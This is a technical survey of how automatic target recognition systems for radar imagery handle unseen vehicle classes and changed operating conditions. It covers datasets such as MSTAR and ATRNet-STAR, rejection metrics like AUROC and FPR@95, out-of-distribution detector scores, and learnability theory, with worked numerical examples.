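# Unseen Classes and Changed Conditions in Automatic Target Recognition

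## New classes, changed conditions and how rejection is measured

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns an object in camera, infrared or radar data to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a type of ship, aircraft or ground vehicle. *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues, 2016) traces the term to a military programme of the early 1980s for navigation and targeting at night, and notes that the technology now has civilian uses too. Much of the open research concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), in which a moving radar combines many echoes into one sharp image. SAR works in the dark and in nearly all weather. But its images look little like photographs, and a small change in viewing angle can rearrange the bright spots that software uses to tell vehicles apart.

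In use, an ATR system receives images of objects from classes absent from its training data, and of objects from known classes in new weather, on new terrain, from new angles or through different sensors. It can reject either kind of image, which means withholding the class label and passing the image on, usually to a human analyst. Rejection is plainly right for an object of a new class, because every label the system has is wrong, but the case for it is much less clear for a known object under changed conditions, because a correct label exists.

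### The library and the forced choice

El-Darymli and colleagues describe a typical SAR system as a series of stages that require progressively more computation. First, a detector scans the whole scene, discards obvious background and cuts out small image chips around possible targets. A second stage discards chips that contain trees, buildings and other clutter. The last stage assigns each remaining chip to a class. The early stages tend to keep doubtful objects, so the final classifier regularly receives objects that are not targets.

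That classifier compares each chip with a library, which covers the classes it has reference or training data for and the conditions represented in that data for each class. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (1998), Dudgeon writes that such a library may hold stored image templates, models of the vehicles, or only a set of parameters such as the weights of a neural network. Dudgeon adds that in most real situations the software will also encounter objects that its library does not describe.

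The arithmetic of classification has no place for those objects. In the standard probabilistic version, the probability of class k given an image x is

P(k | x) = p(x | k) P(k) / Σⱼ p(x | j) P(j)

where p(x | k) measures how well the image fits class k, P(k) is how common the class is, and the sum in the denominator runs over the classes in the library. The results therefore add up to one for any image whatever. Suppose the library holds three equally common vehicles and an unlisted truck drives into view. Its image fits all three badly: the fit is 0.00020 for the first vehicle and 0.00001 for each of the others. The formula then gives the first vehicle 0.00020 / 0.00022, or 91%. Most neural classifiers end in a step with the same property, the softmax, which turns the network's scores for the listed classes into positive numbers and divides each by their total.

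*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes the common remedy of setting a threshold on the class probability, which assumes that unknown objects will receive low probabilities. The truck shows how this assumption can fail, because the division removes the information that nothing in the library fitted well. Dudgeon describes similar safeguards in radar work. The software may answer "none of the above" unless the winning class reaches a minimum probability, or beats the runner-up by a comfortable margin. This can also reject targets that are in the library. Dudgeon writes the chance that the system declares a target of listed type J to be unknown as Prob(unknown | J).

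An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector generalises the idea. It scores each input and flags it as unlike the training data when the score passes a threshold.

### Covariate shift and semantic novelty

Machine learning researchers distinguish the two kinds of unfamiliar input by what happens to the label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of input images x, while p(y | x), the probability of each true label y for a given image, stays the same. Its example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night. Heavier rain or fog than the designers expected also causes covariate shift, as does a camera that starts to produce blurred images.

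In semantic novelty, also known as semantic shift, the true label lies outside the training label set. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, write this as Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅, meaning that the new images and the training images have no class in common. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only that P(Y) differ between training and test. A convoy with twice the usual share of tanks would meet this definition even if every vehicle in it were in the library. The narrower condition is the one that matters for rejection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states that the model should make no prediction where the label space differs, a conclusion that does not follow from the definition of covariate shift.

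The definition of covariate shift fits radar imperfectly, because it assumes that p(y | x) stays fixed. El-Darymli and colleagues point out that under some conditions a target's radar signature can resemble that of a different class. If a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle seen from a new angle produces nearly the same image that only T-72 tanks produced in the training data, then p(y | x) has changed, and a classifier that used to be right about that image is now sometimes wrong. In ATR, "covariate shift" is therefore best read a little loosely, as a known class recorded under conditions that differ from those in training, even if p(y | x) may also have changed.

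One input can show both shifts. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. If a library contains only other tanks on grass, a photograph of an unlisted tank in snow shows both. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that takes a tunnel because its planned bridge is closed. The light changes, and objects may appear that the car's designers never listed. Each shift also varies in degree. Near novelty means unseen classes that closely resemble the known ones, and far novelty means unseen classes that plainly do not. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* similarly divides changes in the input statistics into small and large, and notes that near novelty is generally harder to detect.

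### Operating conditions and confusers

Radar engineers had a vocabulary for much of this by the 1990s. It took shape in MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US defence research programme that developed SAR recognition software and collected the images to test it. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, listed the changes that the programme wanted its software to withstand:

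- a range of depression angles, the angle at which the radar looks down on the scene, with the vehicle turned in any direction
- changes in squint angle, which is how far forward or back the radar looks from the side of the aircraft
- moved parts, such as a rotated turret, and different fitted equipment
- objects that hide part of the target, or whose echoes fall on top of it
- differences between individual vehicles of one class

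Operating conditions are the states of the sensor, target and surroundings when an image is taken. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* (Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross) sorts the conditions in the MSTAR data into target, sensing and environment. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still groups the causes of changed signatures in the same way. *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment* (Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon, 2007) adds a fourth category, the training of the algorithm.

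The addition makes sense because the field's main distinction is defined relative to the training images. El-Darymli and colleagues define standard operating conditions as those the same as, or very close to, the training conditions, and extended operating conditions as those that differ. The same image, taken at a depression angle of 30°, is therefore an extended case for a library built at 17° and a standard case for one built at 30°. El-Darymli and colleagues also say that standard conditions seldom persist in real-world use. The MSTAR programme took this seriously enough to pay for regular independent tests. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) sets out the principles behind three years of these tests, including how the evaluators chose the test conditions.

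For new classes, the corresponding word is "confuser". Dudgeon uses it for objects that software easily mistakes for targets, and explains that adding them all to the library is impractical because engineers may know too little about a confuser to model it and may have too few images of it. El-Darymli and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any object of no interest that reaches the last stage. In the stricter sense, a confuser is an object outside the library that resembles a class inside it, which makes it a case of near novelty. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio make the meaning explicit in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* with the phrase "out-of-library confusers".

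### Why the answer depends on the label set

Whether an object belongs to a new class depends on how fine-grained the labels are. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned only "dog" and "vehicle". By its label, a cat is a new class, but the classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles in general, in which case the cat is an unusual animal. They call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift", and they excluded such cases from the image dataset they built to test detectors on new classes.

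Military labels differ in how specific they are. Dudgeon distinguishes classification into broad groups (tracked or wheeled, tank or truck), recognition of the type (T-72 or M109), and identification of the individual vehicle by serial number, but warns that authors use these terms inconsistently. As an example, a library might contain three armoured vehicles: the tracked T-72 tank, the tracked BMP-2, and the wheeled BTR-70 personnel carrier. The training images show them undamaged, on grass, at a depression angle of 17°. The fine label set has one label for each type, and the coarse set has two labels, "tracked armoured vehicle" and "wheeled armoured vehicle".

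| Input | Fine labels (three types) | Coarse labels (two groups) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-72 at a depression angle of 30° | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
| BMP-2 in snow | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
| T-72 variant with added armour blocks | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
| BTR-70 with heavy battle damage | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
| T-62, a similar tank not in the library | Semantic novelty (near) | Covariate shift |
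| Civilian truck | Semantic novelty (far) | Semantic novelty |

The system should reject the image of the T-62 under the fine labels, because every available answer is wrong. But "tracked armoured vehicle" is correct under the coarse labels, so rejecting the image there would lose a correct answer.

How three other rows are classified depends on the label set. If the coarse labels were "tracked" and "wheeled", the civilian truck would also fall inside the label set. If an analyst needed to know the version of each T-72, the variant would become a new class. The damaged BTR-70 keeps its label as long as the label names a type of vehicle, but if a commander takes "BTR-70" to mean "a vehicle that can still fight", a burnt-out hull falls outside the label set. Only the new angle and the snow are covariate shift under all of these label sets, because they don't change the vehicle.

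The AdaptSAPS test problem shows the same effect. The software under test answers either "target" or "no target". The recommended starting set has only 72 images of a single T-72, serial number 132, at 17°, and 72 images of clutter. Later missions add other combat vehicles, including a wheeled BTR-60 that is new to the software, and the correct answer for each of them is "target". They also include a bulldozer and a military truck as confusers, for which the correct answer is "no target". Wise and colleagues acknowledge that this is one particular definition of "target", written into the program code. Rejecting the BTR-60 as an unknown type would be correct if the labels were vehicle types, but it is unhelpful under this definition.

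### Three radar datasets

Most public evidence on rejection in radar comes from MSTAR or its descendants. According to Wise and colleagues, the programme gathered the public images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996, using an airborne radar that resolved details of about 30 centimetres. They count 17,096 target chips of 11 target types and 23 serial numbers. Other descriptions list 14,557 images of ten types. The difference, 2,539, equals the number of images of "Slicy", an artificial reference object made of simple shapes.

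The ten real vehicles are eight combat types, a military truck and a bulldozer. T-72s account for 11 of the serial numbers, some with fuel barrels or reactive armour, so the data suit tests of variants well. They are less useful for testing angle because, by the same tally, only four of the ten vehicle types have images near 30° or 45°; the rest appear only at 15° and 17°.

Under standard conditions, this dataset no longer separates good methods from mediocre ones. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) put accuracy on it near 99% and note that more than half of studies in the field still rely on it. They also warn that vehicle and background are correlated, so a classifier can learn from the background as well as the vehicle.

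SAMPLE adds simulated images to part of MSTAR. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes the simulation, which used computer models of ten MSTAR vehicles with hatches, doors and equipment set to match photographs from the original collection. The radar images were then simulated with the original collection settings. The public part contains 2,690 images. The close matching removes many differences between simulated and measured images, but an unusual covariate shift remains. Real vehicles have dents and dirt and stand on uneven ground with rocks and plants, while the simulated ones are ideal shapes on a flat, empty, slightly rough surface. This shift matters in practice because few laboratories can afford to fly a radar over every vehicle in every condition. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio later combined SAMPLE with the rest of the public MSTAR images,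 partly to test how software handles objects outside its library.

ATRNet-STAR is much larger and more recent. Liu and colleagues collected 194,324 images of 40 civilian vehicle types from a drone, in two radar bands and at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The vehicles appear in five scenes: city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. Only 11 of the types appear in the woodland and bare soil scenes. Trees and buildings partly hide some of the vehicles, and Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the vehicles away from the image centre because targets in a real search are not neatly centred. The labels form a hierarchy of 4 classes, 21 subclasses and 40 types, so researchers can run the same test with coarse and fine labels.

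None of the three datasets lists snow or battle damage among its conditions, so this data can't be used to test two rows of the table above directly. Liu and colleagues flew when there was no precipitation, mostly at night. The MSTAR vehicles stood on grass, and SAMPLE's measured images come from MSTAR.

### Threshold, AUROC and FPR@95

A detector gives each image a score, and someone must set a threshold to turn that score into a decision. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, the system accepts image x if its score s(x) is at least the threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. Raising τ rejects more unfamiliar objects but also more familiar ones.

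Two summary figures, AUROC and FPR@95, appear in almost every study. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR@95 is the false positive rate, meaning the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts, when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. A lower FPR@95 is better.

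A detector can have a high AUROC and also a high FPR@95. Suppose twenty test images show library vehicles under training conditions. Sixteen of them score 0.90 or more, and the other four score 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Five unfamiliar images score 0.80, 0.65, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.20. The familiar image has the higher score in 16 + 17 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 91 of the 100 possible pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, so the AUROC is 91%. To accept 95% of the familiar images, or 19 out of 20, the threshold must be set at 0.50. Three of the five unfamiliar images are then accepted too, so the FPR@95 is 60%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would reject all five unfamiliar images but would also reject four of the twenty library vehicles.

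Published results show the same pattern. *TriScore* (2026), which proposes a new detector for image classifiers, reports a mean AUROC of 83.47% and a mean FPR@95 of 49.95% over four tests with held-out classes. The detector therefore failed to reject about half of the images from new classes, despite a respectable AUROC. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to write safety requirements as a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, because "a robust OOD detector" gives developers nothing to measure.

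Neither figure reflects how often unfamiliar objects appear. Suppose the detector in the example runs at its 95% threshold on 1,000 familiar images and 50 unfamiliar ones. It rejects 50 of the familiar images and 20 of the unfamiliar ones, so the analyst receives 70 images, 50 of which show vehicles already in the library.

Both figures also depend on which images the tester counts as unfamiliar. Suppose the two lowest scores in the example, 0.30 and 0.20, belong to T-72s seen from a new angle, and the other three unfamiliar images show vehicles outside the library. On those three alone, the AUROC drops from 91% to 85% and the FPR@95 rises from 60% to 100%. At the usual threshold, the detector accepts all three images of new vehicles, and the only unfamiliar images it rejects show a tank that is in its library.

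Yang and colleagues describe another way of counting, failure detection, in which the detector should flag any input the model will misclassify, whatever the cause. If the classifier labels both T-72s and the twenty ordinary images correctly, the detector should accept the T-72s too, and the AUROC on the same 25 scores falls to 77%.

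## What detector scores measure and what theory says they can separate

Most detectors compute their score from the outputs or internal features of the system's existing classifier. Others combine several networks, model the density of the training images, or train the classifier on example outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these scores measures whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data. Their argument is mostly sound, though weaker for detectors that learn from outliers. ATR adds a further problem, because "a different distribution" covers both a new vehicle type and a known tank in snow.

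### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The early layers of a neural classifier turn an image x into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer turns the features into one number per listed class, the logit. If f_k(x) is the logit of class k, the softmax gives the class probabilities

p(k | x) = exp f_k(x) / Σⱼ exp f_j(x)

Three common scores use only these outputs, and in each case a high value means "familiar":

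- maximum softmax probability: max_k p(k | x)
- maximum logit: max_k f_k(x)
- energy score: log Σ_k exp f_k(x)

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the first of these to flag both misclassified images and images from outside the training distribution. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call its negative the "energy", so familiar images have low energy. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), researchers turned to the maximum logit after finding that an earlier method, ODIN, worked mainly because it moved the softmax score back towards the logits.

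The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, so the softmax removes the overall level of the logits and keeps only the gaps between them. Suppose an image of a T-72, which is in the library, gets logits of 8, 2 and 1 for three listed classes, and an image of an unlisted truck gets 4, −2 and −3. The gaps are the same, so both images get a top probability of 99.7%. The maximum logits are 8 and 4, and the energy scores are almost identical to them, so either score can separate the two images. Liu, Owens and colleagues show a real pair like this from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A photograph from one of those classes and a photograph of a house number got softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

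They also argue that the energy score follows p(x), the density of the training data. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Adding 5 to all three of the truck's logits would raise its energy score by 5 but wouldn't change its class probabilities, so the training loss would stay the same. The overall level of the logits is a by-product of training, but it is often useful. In the CIFAR-10 test, the energy score cut the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%.

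All three scores depend on how well the known labels fit. The softmax score measures how clearly one known label fits better than the others, and the other two scores also include some information about how strongly any known label fits.

### Distances between features

Other detectors skip the last layer and compare the image's features, written as a vector z, with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score is

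s(x) = − min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ describes how much the features vary in the training data and how they vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ expresses the distance in units of that variation. If the features are independent, the formula simply counts how many standard deviations the image lies from the class average on each feature, squares these numbers and adds them up.

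The k-nearest-neighbour score is

s(x) = − ‖z − z₍k₎‖

where z₍k₎ is the k-th closest training image. It makes no assumption about the shape of each class, but it treats every feature direction alike. Both scores ask whether the image's features are far from the training features.

### Ensembles, density models and outlier exposure

An ensemble is a group of networks that learned the same task, usually from different random starting points. A Bayesian method instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights θ of one network. Either way, the total uncertainty about the label y splits into two parts:

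H(E_θ[p(y | x, θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ)

Here H is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each network, and the second is the disagreement between networks. Suppose two networks both give 50% to the T-72 and 50% to the BMP-2. The total is one bit, all of it from uncertainty within the networks. If one network instead gives 100% to the T-72 and the other gives 100% to the BMP-2, the total is still one bit, but all of it comes from disagreement. Detectors that focus on disagreement measure how much the models that fit the training data differ on the label.

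A density model learns p(x) from images without labels and scores each image by log p(x), which measures how often the training distribution produces images like it. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove that ranking images by their true density gives the same order as an ideal classifier that separates training images from uniform noise. An image can therefore score well just because it looks nothing like noise. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports results consistent with this explanation. In one test, a density model of CIFAR-10 photographs detected added Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 100% at every strength. For Gaussian blur, the average AUROC was 16%. At the strongest blur it was 4%, meaning the model nearly always ranked a blurred photograph as more familiar than a sharp one.

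Outlier exposure changes the classifier's training. Engineers add a set of sample outliers and teach the network to spread its probability evenly over the K known classes when it sees one. The loss is

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

where ℓ is cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), x′ is a sample outlier, u assigns 1/K to each class, and α sets the weight of the second term. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive what an ideally trained network would then output:

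p*(k | x) = q(x) p(k | x, in) + (1 − q(x)) / K

Here q(x) is the probability that image x comes from the library rather than from the sample outliers, and p(k | x, in) is the probability that x belongs to class k, given that it comes from the library.

The maximum of these probabilities still mixes unfamiliarity with doubt about the label. Suppose the library has three classes, and a poor image of a library vehicle has q = 0.9 and a best class probability of 50%. Its score is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1/3, or 0.48. An outlier with q = 0.3 that would be a T-72 with 99% probability if it were in the library scores 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7/3, or 0.53. The detector therefore ranks the outlier as more familiar, although q alone would rank the two correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the energy score, when trained on outliers, ranks images by q alone in the ideal case. In their experiments, however, the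 methods performed about equally well when trained the same way.

### Why these are the wrong questions

Li and colleagues compare these questions with the one OOD detection is meant to answer: how probable is it that an image comes from a different distribution, given what it looks like? They argue that a classifier often lacks the information needed to answer this, because it learns only the features that separate its own classes. A network can learn to tell a T-72 from a BTR-70 by the T-72's tracks without learning anything that would identify a T-62 as new.

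They demonstrate this with a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. It gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Changing the scoring rule would hardly help, because the logits are computed from the same features. Another small network, trained only on automobiles and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

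To find the limit of what better scoring could achieve in larger models, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier as an "oracle" on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. The familiar images came from ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the unfamiliar ones came from new classes in ImageNet-OOD. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but a classifier with a curved boundary might separate the same features better.

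Much of the error came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated a given set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising textures and nature photographs as unfamiliar. An engineer therefore can't choose the right directions without knowing what kinds of unfamiliar images will appear.

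Scores based on the model's outputs failed in two ways. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate even though the image is familiar. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The model also often assigned labels with high confidence to striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, and the scores did no better than chance on them.

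More data doesn't solve the problem for Bayesian methods. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian final layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the range of plausible models narrowed, and detection got worse until it was close to that of a single network. With unlimited images of the library vehicles, the plausible models would no longer disagree, so disagreement couldn't be used to detect new vehicle types.

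Outlier exposure did improve detection of most new classes in their tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier, though not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. On known classes under covariate shift, such as the same kinds of objects in other photo collections or with added corruption, accuracy fell by more than 10%. That drop is serious for ATR, where a library vehicle in unusual conditions still needs its correct label. Its size probably depends on the training recipe, and these tests used one network with one outlier set. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also finds that existing versions of outlier exposure lower accuracy on familiar data, but presents a modified version that raises it. That gain is on familiar data, not on known classes under changed conditions.

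Even a perfect answer to the question that Li and colleagues prefer would not separate unseen classes from changed conditions, because a T-62 on grass and a T-72 in snow both come from a different distribution than a library of T-72s on grass. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs that are unfamiliar to the model from inputs outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions that the system is supposed to handle. Snow may be unfamiliar to the model and still well within that domain. Li and colleagues accept that designers must choose between generalising to changed conditions and detecting them, and say that many uses call for generalising. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) replies that some changed conditions make the classification task ill-posed, and that detecting those is legitimate.

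### Two worked examples

The first example uses two distributions from Li and colleagues. Suppose a system takes a single measurement x of each object. For familiar objects, x follows N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For unfamiliar objects, x follows N(2,1).

A perfect density model of the familiar objects ranks an object as more familiar the closer x is to zero. It therefore ranks a familiar object X above an unfamiliar object Y whenever |X| < |Y|, which is the same as (Y − X)(Y + X) > 0. Both Y − X and Y + X are normal with mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent. Each is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The product is positive if both are positive or both are negative, so

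AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855

A simpler rule ignores the density and treats lower values of x as more familiar. It ranks the two objects correctly whenever X < Y, which has probability 0.921. This rule beats the perfect density model because the ratio p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) = exp(2 − 2x) falls steadily as x rises. An object at x = −3 is rare in the training data, so the density model flags it as unfamiliar, but it is about 3,000 times more likely under the familiar distribution than under the unfamiliar one.

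The crude rule relies on knowing which side the unfamiliar objects fall on. If they followed N(−2,1) instead, its AUROC would drop to 0.079, while the density model would still reach 0.855. The density model is therefore the better choice when the side is unknown, and the gap between 0.855 and 0.921 is the AUROC lost by not knowing it.

Density also depends on the measurement scale. If radar amplitudes of 1 and 10 have equal density on a linear scale, the density at 10 is ten times the density at 1 on a logarithmic scale. Changing the scale makes the two kinds of object no easier or harder to tell apart, but the density model may rank them differently.

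The second example shows how a detector that uses distance can reject the wrong object. Suppose a network has two independent features, both measured in standard deviations from the average library T-72. One is a nuisance feature that changes with conditions such as the ground surface, and the other reflects vehicle type.

| Object | Nuisance feature | Class feature | Squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
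| Known T-72 on new ground | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| New type of tank on familiar ground | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the features are normally distributed, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary T-72 images lies at a squared distance of 5.99. This threshold rejects the known tank and accepts the new type. No threshold can accept the known tank and reject the new type, because the known tank is farther away than the new type. A threshold low enough to reject the new type would also reject at least 61% of ordinary T-72 images.

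Using only the class feature would put the two in the right order, with squared distances of 0 and 1. This kind of selection helped in the tests by Li and colleagues, but in both cases it requires knowing which feature matters. Near novelty would still not be easy to detect, because 32% of ordinary T-72 images also lie more than one standard deviation from the average on that feature.

A broader library would also help. If adding images from more kinds of ground tripled the standard deviation of the nuisance feature, the known tank would lie one standard deviation away instead of three, and its squared distance would fall from 9 to 1.

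### How invariance hides changed conditions

A good classifier should ignore the ground surface. Engineers encourage this by training on shifted, cropped and recoloured copies of each image, and by using network designs that respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. But if a network ignores a condition, its features don't show when that condition changes. Li and colleagues point out that using such a network's predictions to detect covariate shift works against its design.

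Part of this happens without deliberate effort. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) gives a linear example with inputs of the form x = y·a + s. The label y is +1 or −1, the vector a is the direction in which the two classes differ, and s is everything else. The network computes features z = Ax and is trained with a penalty on large weights. Weights that respond to s add to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best A keeps only the direction a. A change δ at right angles to a then has no effect on the features, because Aδ = 0. For the T-72 on new ground, the squared distance falls from 9 to 0, so the detector no longer raises a false alarm, but it also can't warn that the ground has changed.

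The same team proved a more general version in *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025). Suppose all training images share one domain, such as a single sensor or visual style, and the features that identify the domain are independent of those that identify the class. A network that keeps only the information it needs to predict the label then keeps no information about the domain. Real networks discard less information than this. Independence can also fail in ATR. Vehicle and background are correlated in MSTAR, so background features help predict the label and a network may keep them. New terrain might then be detectable from the features, but it might also lead to the wrong label.

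*Beyond the Class Subspace* measured the effect on eight image datasets, each from a single domain, such as satellite images or tissue samples. In six of them, the variation in a network's 2,048 features was concentrated in about as many directions as there were classes. The paper also bounds how well the k-nearest-neighbour score can separate the two kinds of input:

W₁(familiar scores, unfamiliar scores) ≤ L(ε + 4τ²), with L ≤ 1

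W₁ measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match the other. The bound is small if familiar and unfamiliar images differ little in the class directions (small ε) and vary little outside them (small τ). Similar bounds hold for the softmax and energy scores.

These conditions held only partly. Unfamiliar images usually had somewhat more activity outside the class directions than familiar ones, a difference that a distance score can detect. Averaged over the eight datasets, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 91% on images from other domains, compared with 81% for the softmax score. On unseen classes from the same domain, the Mahalanobis score reached only 72% and the softmax score 73%.

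The images from other domains differed in subject as well as style, often greatly, as when a satellite image classifier was shown handwritten digits. These tests therefore don't isolate covariate shift, but they show that a classifier can lose even very obvious signs that its input has changed.

### What pretraining and sample outliers can fix

If a classifier discards useful features, a network that learned from a wider range of images may still have them. *Beyond the Class Subspace* applied a Mahalanobis score to the unmodified features of DINOv2, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of unlabelled images. The score distinguished satellite photographs from images of other domains with an AUROC of 99.6%. For satellite photographs of unseen land-use classes, the AUROC was 62%, worse than for the specialised classifiers.

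*Domain Feature Collapse* therefore uses DINOv2 to reject images from other domains, then checks the rest for unseen classes with the specialised classifier. Across ten datasets, with k-nearest-neighbour scores in both stages, the AUROC was 99.2% for other domains and 75.8% for unseen classes. The filter made images from other domains easy to detect but barely changed the detection of unseen classes. Such a filter could also reject known vehicles if a new sensor changes the images enough.

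Larger pretrained models are better at detecting new classes. Li and colleagues found that the FPR@95 of the maximum logit on ImageNet-OOD was 80% for a standard ResNet-50 network and 45% for the largest version of DINOv2. Even with that model, their oracle had an error of more than 5%. Some of the gains in other models came from pretraining on the new classes themselves. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and models pretrained on that collection detected the new classes much better than their accuracy alone would predict. For ATR, this suggests that pretraining will help most if it includes vehicles similar to the likely confusers.

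Using sample outliers is a more direct reply to Li and colleagues. Bitterwolf and colleagues' q(x) is the probability that an image comes from the library rather than from another distribution. This is the right kind of quantity to estimate, but the other distribution is the sample set, and real unfamiliar objects may look different. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unseen" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* also finds that outlier exposure works much better when the sample outliers resemble those in the test.

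Engineers can also specify what the system should reject by choosing which outliers to train it on. Unlisted vehicles in varied weather would teach it to respond to vehicle type, while library vehicles in snow would teach it to reject snow.

### What the learnability theorems require

The tests above concern particular methods, but learning theory addresses whether any method could succeed with familiar training data alone. In this theory, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error in every situation a given theorem covers.

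Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that OOD detection is not learnable in this sense across all situations. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the first worked example, if half of all objects are unfamiliar, the best rule is to reject those with x above 1, which misjudges 16% of each kind. If only 1% are unfamiliar, the best cut-off is about 3.3. This share can't be estimated from familiar training data, so no algorithm can find the right cut-off for every case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that the designer knows the share, and note that detection can then be learnable despite some overlap.

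Fang and colleagues show that even without the overlap, detection can remain unlearnable when the available detection rules have limited flexibility, as those of ordinary neural networks do. They find that, without overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 grey levels has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions.

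Garov and Chaudhuri extend the negative result to detectors of unlimited flexibility, and to a weaker form of learnability in which the amount of training data needed may differ from one situation to another. The result holds because any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many situations. A gap between two training images might contain library vehicles that the sample missed, or a new type.

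They then identify assumptions that make detection learnable in the weaker sense:

- Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are at least some fixed distance τ apart.
- They don't overlap, and the probability density of one of them changes smoothly.
- They don't overlap, and the familiar inputs have a density and fill a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes.

If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, a fixed amount of training data is enough for every situation covered under the first two assumptions, but not under the third.

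The algorithm behind the first result accepts an input only if it would be familiar in every situation consistent with the training data. When the gap τ is known, the algorithm is a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts any input within τ of a training example. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to distance scores, provided that the gap exists in the features the detector uses. The network that confused dogs with cats had lost that gap. Near novelty also makes τ small, so more training data is needed. If each feature ranges over ten times τ, a grid with cells of width τ has 100 cells for two features and ten billion for ten. Real images may occupy only a small part of the grid, but the training set has to cover that part.

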